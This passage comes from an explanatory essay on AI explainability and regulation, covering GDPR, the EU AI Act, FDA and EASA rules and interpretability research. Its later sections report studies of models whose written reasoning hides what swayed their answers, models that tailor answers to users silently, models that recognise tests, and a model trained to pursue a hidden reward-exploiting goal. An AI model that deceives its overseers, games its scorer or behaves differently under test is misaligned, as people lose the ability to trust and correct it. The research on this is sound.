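The Austrian phone customer relied on a different law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that this means a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data. If a scoring company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

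This goes further than Regulation B, because a list of factors does not explain how a company used them. But the Court demanded an understandable account of the decision, which does not necessarily require an understandable model. Even with a black box, the company could report how far changes in the customer's data would have altered the result, as the Court suggested. It is less clear how many such comparisons would be enough to explain the procedure and principles. The ruling does not require the company to show that its factors are intuitive, or that they cause people to miss payments.

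The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough to "enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", where deployers are the organisations that use the system. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and when it may fail, but they need to describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard its output and stop it. A developer could probably satisfy both articles with a black box if it came with thorough test results and a practical way to overrule it.

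Article 86 gives the person affected a right to have the deployer explain what role the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". An American lender can't explain a refusal just by reporting a low score, but a European bank might argue that the low score was the main element of its decision, and the article's wording does not settle whether that explanation would be enough. The right covers a loan applicant but not most patients, because medical devices fall under a different annex of the Act.

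The EU has postponed much of this. In June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments that simplify the rules, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a part of the Act that has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The EU also postponed the provisions that define those systems, so people may be unable to use the right before December 2027. These dates do not affect the Austrian customer's right under the GDPR.

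### Software that a doctor can check

In American medicine, a developer can sometimes supply an explanation where it would otherwise have to supply proof. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from the rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration interprets them in final guidance from January 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Roughly, the software must:

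1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces;
2. work from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a blood test result;
3. support a health professional's decision without directing it;
4. enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations.

Software that fails one of these conditions counts as a device, and its maker may have to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it.

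To explain the "basis" of a recommendation, the FDA recommends telling the doctor in plain language what information the software uses, its general method, which patients the data came from and how well it did in clinical studies. This is more than a list of factors but less than the full workings of the model. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. The guidance is not binding, so developers can find another way to let doctors review the basis of a recommendation.

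A doctor with this information would have known that the pneumonia model's data included no patients treated at home, but might not have known that the model rated asthma as protective.

Two of the FDA's worked examples, transcribed in the consultancy Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), describe programs that tell doctors too little. One program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because the doctor cannot find out what it takes from the patient's record, how varied the 100,000 cases were, or which variables mattered most for this patient. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies, also fails. The doctor knows its inputs but can't read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient. A similar program for cancer drugs passes because it provides the full studies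 and shows which ones match best. If those studies are randomized trials, the doctor also gets causal evidence about the drugs, though the FDA does not require them to be.

The requirement to use ordinary medical information comes closest to demanding an intuitive reason. The FDA expects "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines or peer-reviewed studies, to support the inputs' relevance. A program that predicted heart disease from breakfast fruit would not meet this requirement, however accurate it was, though its maker could still submit it to the FDA as a device. Published evidence is a better test than whether a doctor can think of an explanation, but programs based on unpublished discoveries still have to take the harder route of submission as a device.

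The FDA can also treat software as a device because it informs urgent decisions. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if it meets the other conditions. A version that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours does not qualify. An official explained at a town hall that the doctor would not have enough time to consider the basis of the prediction (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The FDA also warns that people in a hurry are more likely to over-rely on a computer's suggestion.

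A doctor who has time to review a recommendation may still review it poorly. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were under no time pressure, and heatmaps did not keep the biased model from misleading them. The FDA accepts that developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but at the town hall it had no specific recommendations for how to test this. A developer could supply every item on the FDA's list and still not know whether doctors would catch a bad recommendation. The same applies to language models, which the official said may qualify if they sufficiently enable independent review.

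Programs that read scans can't qualify because they analyse images, so their makers have to follow the device rules. In 2018, for instance, the FDA allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes. The clinic gets one of two results, either to refer the patient to a specialist or to test again in a year, and needs no reason for either. In its announcement, the FDA cited a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, in which the program correctly identified 87.4 percent of those with more than mild damage and 89.5 percent of those without it.

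If 200 of a clinic's 1,000 diabetic patients had that kind of damage, then at these rates the program would miss about 25 of them and refer about 84 other patients unnecessarily. A health service could use those figures to decide whether the program was worth having, but it could not get them from an explanation of any single result.

### Utah's first hundred patients

Utah has allowed AI systems to prescribe medicine, starting with renewals, under supervision that loosens as the systems build a track record. Patients using the startup Doctronic's system request a drug they already take and answer questions about their health, and the system sends suitable renewals to the pharmacy. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that people would check the early renewals, and that the system would later work alone except when it referred a case to a person.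 The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from starting new prescriptions, handling controlled drugs or changing treatment plans.

On 5 October 2026, a second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

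This arrangement requires proof that the AI performs well, and a physician checks its prescriptions for the first patients. The physician can judge whether a prescription is sensible without knowing how the AI chose it. There is already evidence that the drugs treat acne, so the AI only has to match the treatment to the patient.

A hundred patients is not many, however. Suppose that the list includes retinoid creams, which doctors usually avoid prescribing in pregnancy, and that the AI never takes pregnancy into account. If 1 patient in 100 is pregnant, the chance that the first 100 include no pregnant patient is

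0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

In that case the physician could approve every prescription and learn nothing about the flaw. By the 500th patient, the chance that none has been pregnant falls below 1 percent. But reviews after the 100th patient come too late to stop the prescription being reviewed, so they mainly protect later patients.

The weekly samples have a similar limit. If the AI treated 1,000 people a week and made a serious mistake with one of them, a physician who checked 50 prescriptions each week would find such a mistake about once in 20 weeks. By then about 20 patients would have received the wrong treatment. Larger samples would help, as would checking more prescriptions from groups at special risk.

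Even an explanation as modest as a list of the AI's inputs would be valuable here. Anyone reading it would see within a minute that pregnancy was missing, much as reading the pneumonia rules revealed the problem with asthma. The list would not show how often the AI makes other mistakes, which the physicians' reviews are meant to measure. Neither the list nor the reviews would show whether the patients' skin improved. That would require following up the patients, ideally alongside a comparable group whose treatment a doctor had chosen.

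### Engineers, pilots and accident investigators

Aviation regulators can rely less on learning from early mistakes, because one could kill everyone on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper in March 2024. The first is learning assurance, which means showing that a model meets its requirements and performs well enough on new data. "Without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical," EASA writes. A developer of American medical software can sometimes offer an explanation instead of the evidence that a device would need, but EASA wants both, starting with the evidence.

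EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. The appropriate detail and timing depend on who needs the information. For example, a camera-based system that guides pilots to a runway might mistake a shining taxiway for the runway on a wet evening.

Engineers and certification authorities need a detailed account of how the model behaves across many flights. EASA lists among their needs to "establish causal relationships between the input and the output of the model". This demand concerns causation in the program rather than in the world, so engineers can meet it by experiment. They could take thousands of runway images, remove the painted markings or add reflections, and see when the system makes errors. EASA also mentions heatmaps and local approximations,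 the family that includes LIME, but only as illustrations, because research on them is still developing.

Pilots on approach have seconds to decide whether to trust the system. A heatmap of the camera image would probably distract them. EASA says pilots need explanations that suit the operation and help them anticipate and understand what the system does. In this case, the most useful information might be a warning that the system has low confidence or has not been tested in the current conditions.

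EASA asks for systems that estimate confidence in their outputs and monitor their own inputs. The monitoring should check that each input lies within the range for which the developer guarantees performance, and that the inputs together have the expected distribution. For example, every image on a winter route might be within the permitted range of brightness, but the images as a whole might be much darker than those in the tests, which a check of the range alone would miss.

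Accident investigators need records of what the camera captured, the system's output and its confidence level, because the pilots may be dead and the conditions will have changed. Partly for this reason, EASA wants the recorded data to include the monitoring results. It distinguishes recording for accident investigation from routine recording, which airlines use to watch for safety problems and which does not require a crash-protected recorder.

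Investigators could run the system again with the recorded images and the same version of the software. If it found the real runway after they removed the reflection from the image, they would know that the reflection had caused the error. They would not yet know whether the error had caused the accident. Perhaps the pilots had seen the taxiway and would have pulled up in time if an engine had not failed. To settle that, investigators would need to know what would have happened with a correct output, which depends on the crew, the weather and the aircraft as well as the software. An explanation displayed during the flight would be useful evidence of what the pilots knew, but it might misdescribe what the software computed.

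EASA also proposes rules for models that imitate a slower simulation, as PkANN did for the cosmologists. Aircraft designers often start from a physics-based simulation, and EASA wants them to document how accurate it is and how much uncertainty the imitation adds. This is the closest the concept paper comes to demanding a causal justification for a prediction about the world, and engineers can meet the demand because they already know the physics. EASA does not extend it to models that learn directly from camera images, for which no equivalent theory exists.

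None of this was binding law by September 2026. EASA had published its first proposed rules in November 2025 in response to the AI Act, which applies its requirements for high-risk systems to aircraft through EASA's own rules. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet answered them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) advised other authorities that an explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context".

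In June 2026, EASA released a newer version of the concept paper for comment. It covers advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent. If nobody in the cockpit can act on a warning, testing beforehand and good recordings would matter even more.

### What each side accepts as assurance

People who argue for accuracy and people who argue for explanation would both accept much of what these regulators ask for. In the table, London is the main example of the first group, and Caruana, Rudin, and Selbst and Barocas are examples of the second.

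| Form of assurance | Those who argue for accuracy | Those who argue for explanation | Where regulators ask for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on cases like those the model will meet | The main evidence of reliability | Necessary, but can miss dangerous patterns | FDA device rules, EASA, Article 13 |
| A trial of using the model | The best evidence of benefit | Valuable, after a check for obvious dangers | No general requirement in the rules above |
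| A record of the purpose, data and limits | Yes, to keep the model to tasks it has passed | Yes, to judge the developers' choices | FDA guidance, EASA, Article 13 |
| Checks after people start using the model | Yes | Yes | Utah, EASA |
| A model that people can read | Helpful, but not a condition of use | Expected for serious decisions, unless a black box is clearly better | No general requirement in the rules above |
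| True reasons for the person affected | Beside the point when judging reliability | Yes, so that people can challenge decisions | Regulation B, the GDPR, Article 86 |

The two sides agree most about the record of purpose, data and limits. London would use it to stop a hospital from applying the pneumonia model to a question its data could not answer, and Selbst and Barocas would use the same document to find out why the developers had chosen that question.

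They also agree about monitoring. EASA classes confidence estimates and alarms for unfamiliar inputs as explainability, but someone who cares only about accuracy would want them too. Both groups can accept a black box if a competent person independently checks every output. EASA similarly suggests that a software tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully verifies its results, but that a tool people rely on without checking should meet a standard that rises with the risk.

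Regulators still disagree about how much accuracy to give up for a model that people can understand, though trials could at least show them how much they would lose.

Better tests would not settle the disagreement about giving reasons to the person affected, because an accuracy figure would not help an applicant discover that the lender had the wrong car on file.

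## Plausible reasons and actual causes in language models

If a bank used a large language model to assess loans, a rejected applicant could ask it for the reason. A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time after training on enormous amounts of writing, and the reason it gave would probably make sense. A table of SHAP scores may leave people with no idea why an input matters, but a language model rarely has trouble producing an intuitive explanation because it has learned from countless explanations that people wrote. It is harder to know whether the explanation correctly describes why the model made its decision. If the model refused the loan because of the applicant's neighbourhood, the bank could not lawfully give the applicant's income as the reason, however reasonable that sounded.

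Afroogh and colleagues call these accounts self-explanations. LIME used a separate model to explain Steve's refusal, whereas here the same network makes the decision and explains it. A language model can do a task in one way and describe doing it in another, so it may not be the best source on its own decisions, even though a person usually is.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known example comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model, when it adds two-digit numbers. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something people can recognize, such as "a number ending in 6". For 36 + 59, they found two paths working in parallel:

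1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The network then combines the results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. The estimate only has to be within about five of the true sum, because the last digit then identifies the exact number.

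When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But the researchers had traced the same conversation and found that the same two paths had produced the 95. Claude's reply is partly right, since the network does combine the 6 with the 9, but they found no step in which it carries a 1. Claude gave an intuitive but inaccurate explanation of a nonintuitive causal process.

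Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why the reasons a model gives differ from the actual causes of its answers. People describe carrying when they explain addition, so a model trained on their writing learns to give the same explanation. But it has to learn to do the sums without such a guide, so it develops its own method, and nothing in training makes the explanation match that method.

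The false explanation does no harm here because anybody can check that 36 + 59 is 95. A loan applicant has no such check.

### Changing a value inside the network

The features might only be associated with the answer, as dancing was with rain. To find out whether they cause it, researchers experiment on the network:

1. They run the model on a prompt and record its internal values and its output.
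2. They run it again on the same prompt, but change one of the internal values, or a group of them.
3. They let the rest of the computation continue and compare the two outputs.

Lindsey and colleagues did this with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude's answer was Austin. The network might have memorized that answer, or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found by using a similar prompt about Oakland. The output changed to Sacramento:

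output(Dallas prompt) = Austin

output(Dallas prompt, do(state = California)) = Sacramento

A purely memorized answer would not have changed in this way, so the intermediate step affects the answer. The researchers also found signs of a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the longer route.

One of the addition features, for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, was unexpectedly also active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

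In one of these experiments, the prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude answered visual disturbances. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features representing it were active inside the network. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem better.

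So the network's internal representation of preeclampsia was a cause of its answer. Like the high score for insulin in the kidney model, this is a fact about the model. The experiment does not show that this woman has preeclampsia or that preeclampsia disturbs vision.

Deciding what to change is hard because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable network, with 30 million features, to imitate parts of the original. This second model is only an approximation, as in LIME, but unlike LIME's users, the researchers treated the result as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on the original network.

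The method gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those cases, the method reveals only a small fraction of what the network does. Anthropic said at the time that understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort.

### Matching a simple causal model to a network

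A complete list of active features might be accurate but far too long to understand. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) and later papers, Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, a stricter way of stating a short explanation. The method matches a simple causal model to a complex network and tests whether the two respond to interventions in the same way. Karimi regards such simple models as necessary because nobody can follow billions of separate parts.

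For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A simple causal model of how it does this is

S = a + b

output = S + c

The researchers propose that a certain group of the network's internal values, N, plays the role of S, the sum of the first two numbers. They run the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and record N, which should represent 9. Then they run it on 1 + 2 + 3, but replace N with the recorded values. If they are right about N, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

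The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for this variable, if the two agree for every pair of inputs x and x′:

network(x, do(N = N(x′))) = simple model(x, do(S = S(x′)))

Here N(x′) and S(x′) are the values of N and S when the input is x′. Real networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers often report how frequently the two agree.

The intuitive explanation, that the model carries the one, could be tested in the same way, so an experiment could refute it. It requires a variable that is 1 when the last digits add up to ten or more, as in 36 + 59, and 0 when they do not, as in 32 + 51. The two-path account has no such variable. If some group of internal values played that role, copying those values from the second sum into the first would change the answer from 95 to 85, because the tens would now be 3 + 5 + 0.

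Researchers still have to limit which calculations they apply to N before comparing it with S. Otherwise, they could do the addition themselves in that step and credit the network with it. A good match may also hide rare exceptions. A simple model that agrees with the network 99 percent of the time is an excellent summary, but someone worried about rare and dangerous behaviour may care most about the other 1 percent.

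### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Claude's explanation of its addition came after the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought, so the text might be part of how they reach the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes:

prompt → reasoning → answer

prompt → answer

In the first, the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning, much as smoking had some of its effect through tar in the lung cancer example. The second bypasses the reasoning. If the answer depends entirely on this second path, the reasoning played no more part in producing it than the linear model that explained Steve's refusal played in that refusal. Researchers can check by inserting a mistake into a step of the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on that step.

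Another test adds a hint to the prompt and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the hint made a model switch to that answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the more detailed explanations were not more trustworthy.

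Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, though the rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. Among the hint types, the rate was lowest (35.5 percent) when the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer before, and highest (79.4 percent) when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key.

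These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the criteria for an acknowledgement were probably looser. Two methods of scoring the same answers also gave different results. For the hints about a professor, the rate of acknowledgement was 53.9 percent by one method and 97.3 percent by the other. The first method tested whether the reasoning relied on the hint, while the second could accept just a mention of the professor.

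Using a keyword search, Young also found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Developers often keep the full reasoning private, so an engineer at the bank might see that the neighbourhood affected a decision when the applicant could not.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to consider option C first. The model then writes a good chemical argument for C, and its final answer depends on that argument. The reasoning is incomplete, but everything in it contributed to the answer. The omission might not matter to a chemist checking the argument, but it would badly mislead someone investigating whether the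 model defers to professors.

Later tests have used more realistic influences. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. They then asked about matters like a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They measured how often an answer followed the user's preference without any record in the reasoning of a decision to do so:

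silent tailoring = F × (1 − R)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and R is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. If half of the answers follow the preference (F = 0.5) and the reasoning records the decision in 60 percent of those (R = 0.6), then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, of all answers are silently tailored.

In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the preference had to be inferred from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. It also recorded the decision less often when the information came from a software tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. This is a problem for the bank because a model that assesses loans would get much of its information from documents and databases.

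Newer models have not clearly improved. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. The company wants ways to audit models beyond reading what they write. By contrast, Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Anthropic's internal tests showed less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. But they also found that none of the three leading developers publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

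*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot do the task without it, as with a long calculation. On easier tasks, a model may keep writing out reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. Davies and Bearman note that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing anything out, so people may be able to rely on written reasoning for fewer tasks than before.

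### Self-explanations that predict what a model will do

An explanation that leaves things out may still be useful if it helps people predict the model's other decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models. A model might get a description of a patient, judge whether the patient had heart disease and explain its judgement. Other language models then predicted what it would conclude about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure of success was

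(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent, which is the share of errors the explanation removed.

The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent. Their self-explanations were also more helpful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were more capable. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model, as well as general knowledge about which reasons sound sensible.

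But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that one should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the principle it had given, though reasonable, did not determine its decision.

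Researchers can also ask a model what change to the input would have led to a different answer, then make that change and check whether the answer differs. The Court of Justice suggested something similar for credit scores. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that models' success at this rose by about 12 percentage points each time their size doubled. Size may not help with every kind of explanation, though. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the commercial models, and Young found no strong relationship between size and acknowledging hints.

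Predicting the output is still different from knowing the mechanism. Someone who wrongly believed that Claude carried the one would predict its answer correctly whenever it added correctly, but would be more likely to go wrong when it made a mistake. A person who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, which is ten too low. A network that combines a last digit with a rough estimate could also get 105, which is ten too high, if its estimate were 101. Anyone who wants to know what errors to look for needs the true account.

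### When a model may recognise a test

Unlike a hurricane model, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because prompts written as tests often contain signs that they are tests. Gema and colleagues found that the rate of reasoning that mentioned being evaluated stayed below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of their 15 models, but reached 14.1 percent for Kimi K2.6. Anthropic reported that written signs of recognizing a test were significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. These measurements leave out any recognition that never appears in the text.

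Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 percent of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, 1,000 of them would reveal about ten failures. If it recognised 90 percent of them, the expected number would fall to one, and the chance of seeing no failures at all would be

(1 − 0.1 × 0.01)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

The pneumonia network failed in Indiana because the X-rays there were different, and testing it there exposed the problem. But if a language model recognised every test and behaved differently during it, more tests of the same kind would not show how it behaves in use, however many were run.

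A model that recognises tests may behave no worse outside them. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6 Astra behaved better overall than its predecessor, which is still some evidence that it also does so outside tests. But six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Access to a model's internal values can strengthen the evidence. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being tested, then reran some of the tests. In some cases the model misbehaved more often. The researchers could learn this without understanding most of what the network was doing.

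### How much of the mechanism people need to understand

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that researchers urgently need to understand what happens inside advanced AI. A passage quoted in EDRM's *Dario Amodei Warns of the Danger of Black Box AI* (2025) describes the long-term goal as a kind of brain scan that would probably detect many sorts of problem, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI, to find a problem, treat it and check whether the treatment is working. ZME Science reported that Anthropic wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

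Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit the biases of the automated system that scored its answers. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found features related to it inside the network. The experiment shows that looking inside a model can reveal something its self-explanation leaves out, though not how often researchers would find a problem that nobody had planted.

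Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of effort had produced little of practical use, and that nobody should expect to compress an enormous network into an account short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended working from the top down, starting with broad patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, without first tracing how individual parts produce them.

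Their argument about size is a convincing objection to explaining a whole network. It is weaker against narrower questions, since Lindsey and colleagues showed that a representation of Texas affected Claude's answer without needing to understand all of Claude. But safety often depends on broad claims, such as that a model will never sabotage its users' work. Explaining a quarter of the prompts one tries, all of them short, is far from enough to support such a claim.

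Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a position between these two after a disappointing result with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for dividing a network's activity into readable features. In March 2025, the team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the network's internal values. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They recommended starting with a specific safety problem, trying the simplest method first and measuring whether it helps, instead of trying to reverse-engineer networks completely.

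A linear probe that detects harmful intent is a predictive model. The internal values it uses may be associated with harmful prompts without affecting how the network responds. This association is enough to flag harmful prompts, but not to change the network's behaviour.

Amodei remained optimistic in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and reported that researchers could identify tens of millions of features in Claude and trace some of the circuits that connect them. But in November 2026, weeks before Anthropic's target date, Davies and Bearman still hoped for future methods that would reveal as much as written reasoning does.

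Developers can reasonably follow the DeepMind team's approach for problems they already know how to look for, because they can measure whether a tool finds them. The argument for the more ambitious research is that it might reveal problems nobody has thought of, just as reading the pneumonia rules led the researchers to ask about asthma.

### Explanations for a machine to check

All these approaches end with a person understanding something. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, is trying to remove that step by having computers find and check formal explanations of a network's behaviour. These explanations could be as long and strange as the network itself.

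Its starting point is *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), in which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument supports an estimate that further arguments can change, whereas a proof establishes its conclusion for certain. If nothing is known about how two things are related, the estimate treats them as independent.

Suppose a model that handles payments would make a disastrous transfer only if two internal conditions, A and B, held at the same time, and each holds for 1 input in 1,000. The first estimate is

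P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) = 1 in 1,000,000

Now suppose the computer finds that the same unusual kind of invoice tends to trigger both conditions, so that B holds half the time when A does. The estimate becomes

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 1 in 2,000

This is 500 times higher. The new argument might involve thousands of unnamed internal values, and no person would find it intuitive or even read it. People would only have to understand and trust the procedure that turns arguments into estimates.

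Such a method could be most valuable for failures too rare to appear in tests. If the true rate were 1 in a million, 10,000 random tests would have only a 1 percent chance of including any failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating such rates in very small language models. Methods that extrapolated from the network's internal values did better than random sampling. But methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better still, and those don't require an explanation of the network. The center has since set an explicit goal of outperforming random sampling by using the network's structure.

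Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the inputs the researchers specified. If criminals began sending the unusual invoice on purpose, disastrous transfers would become far more common than 1 in 2,000, even though the network had not changed.
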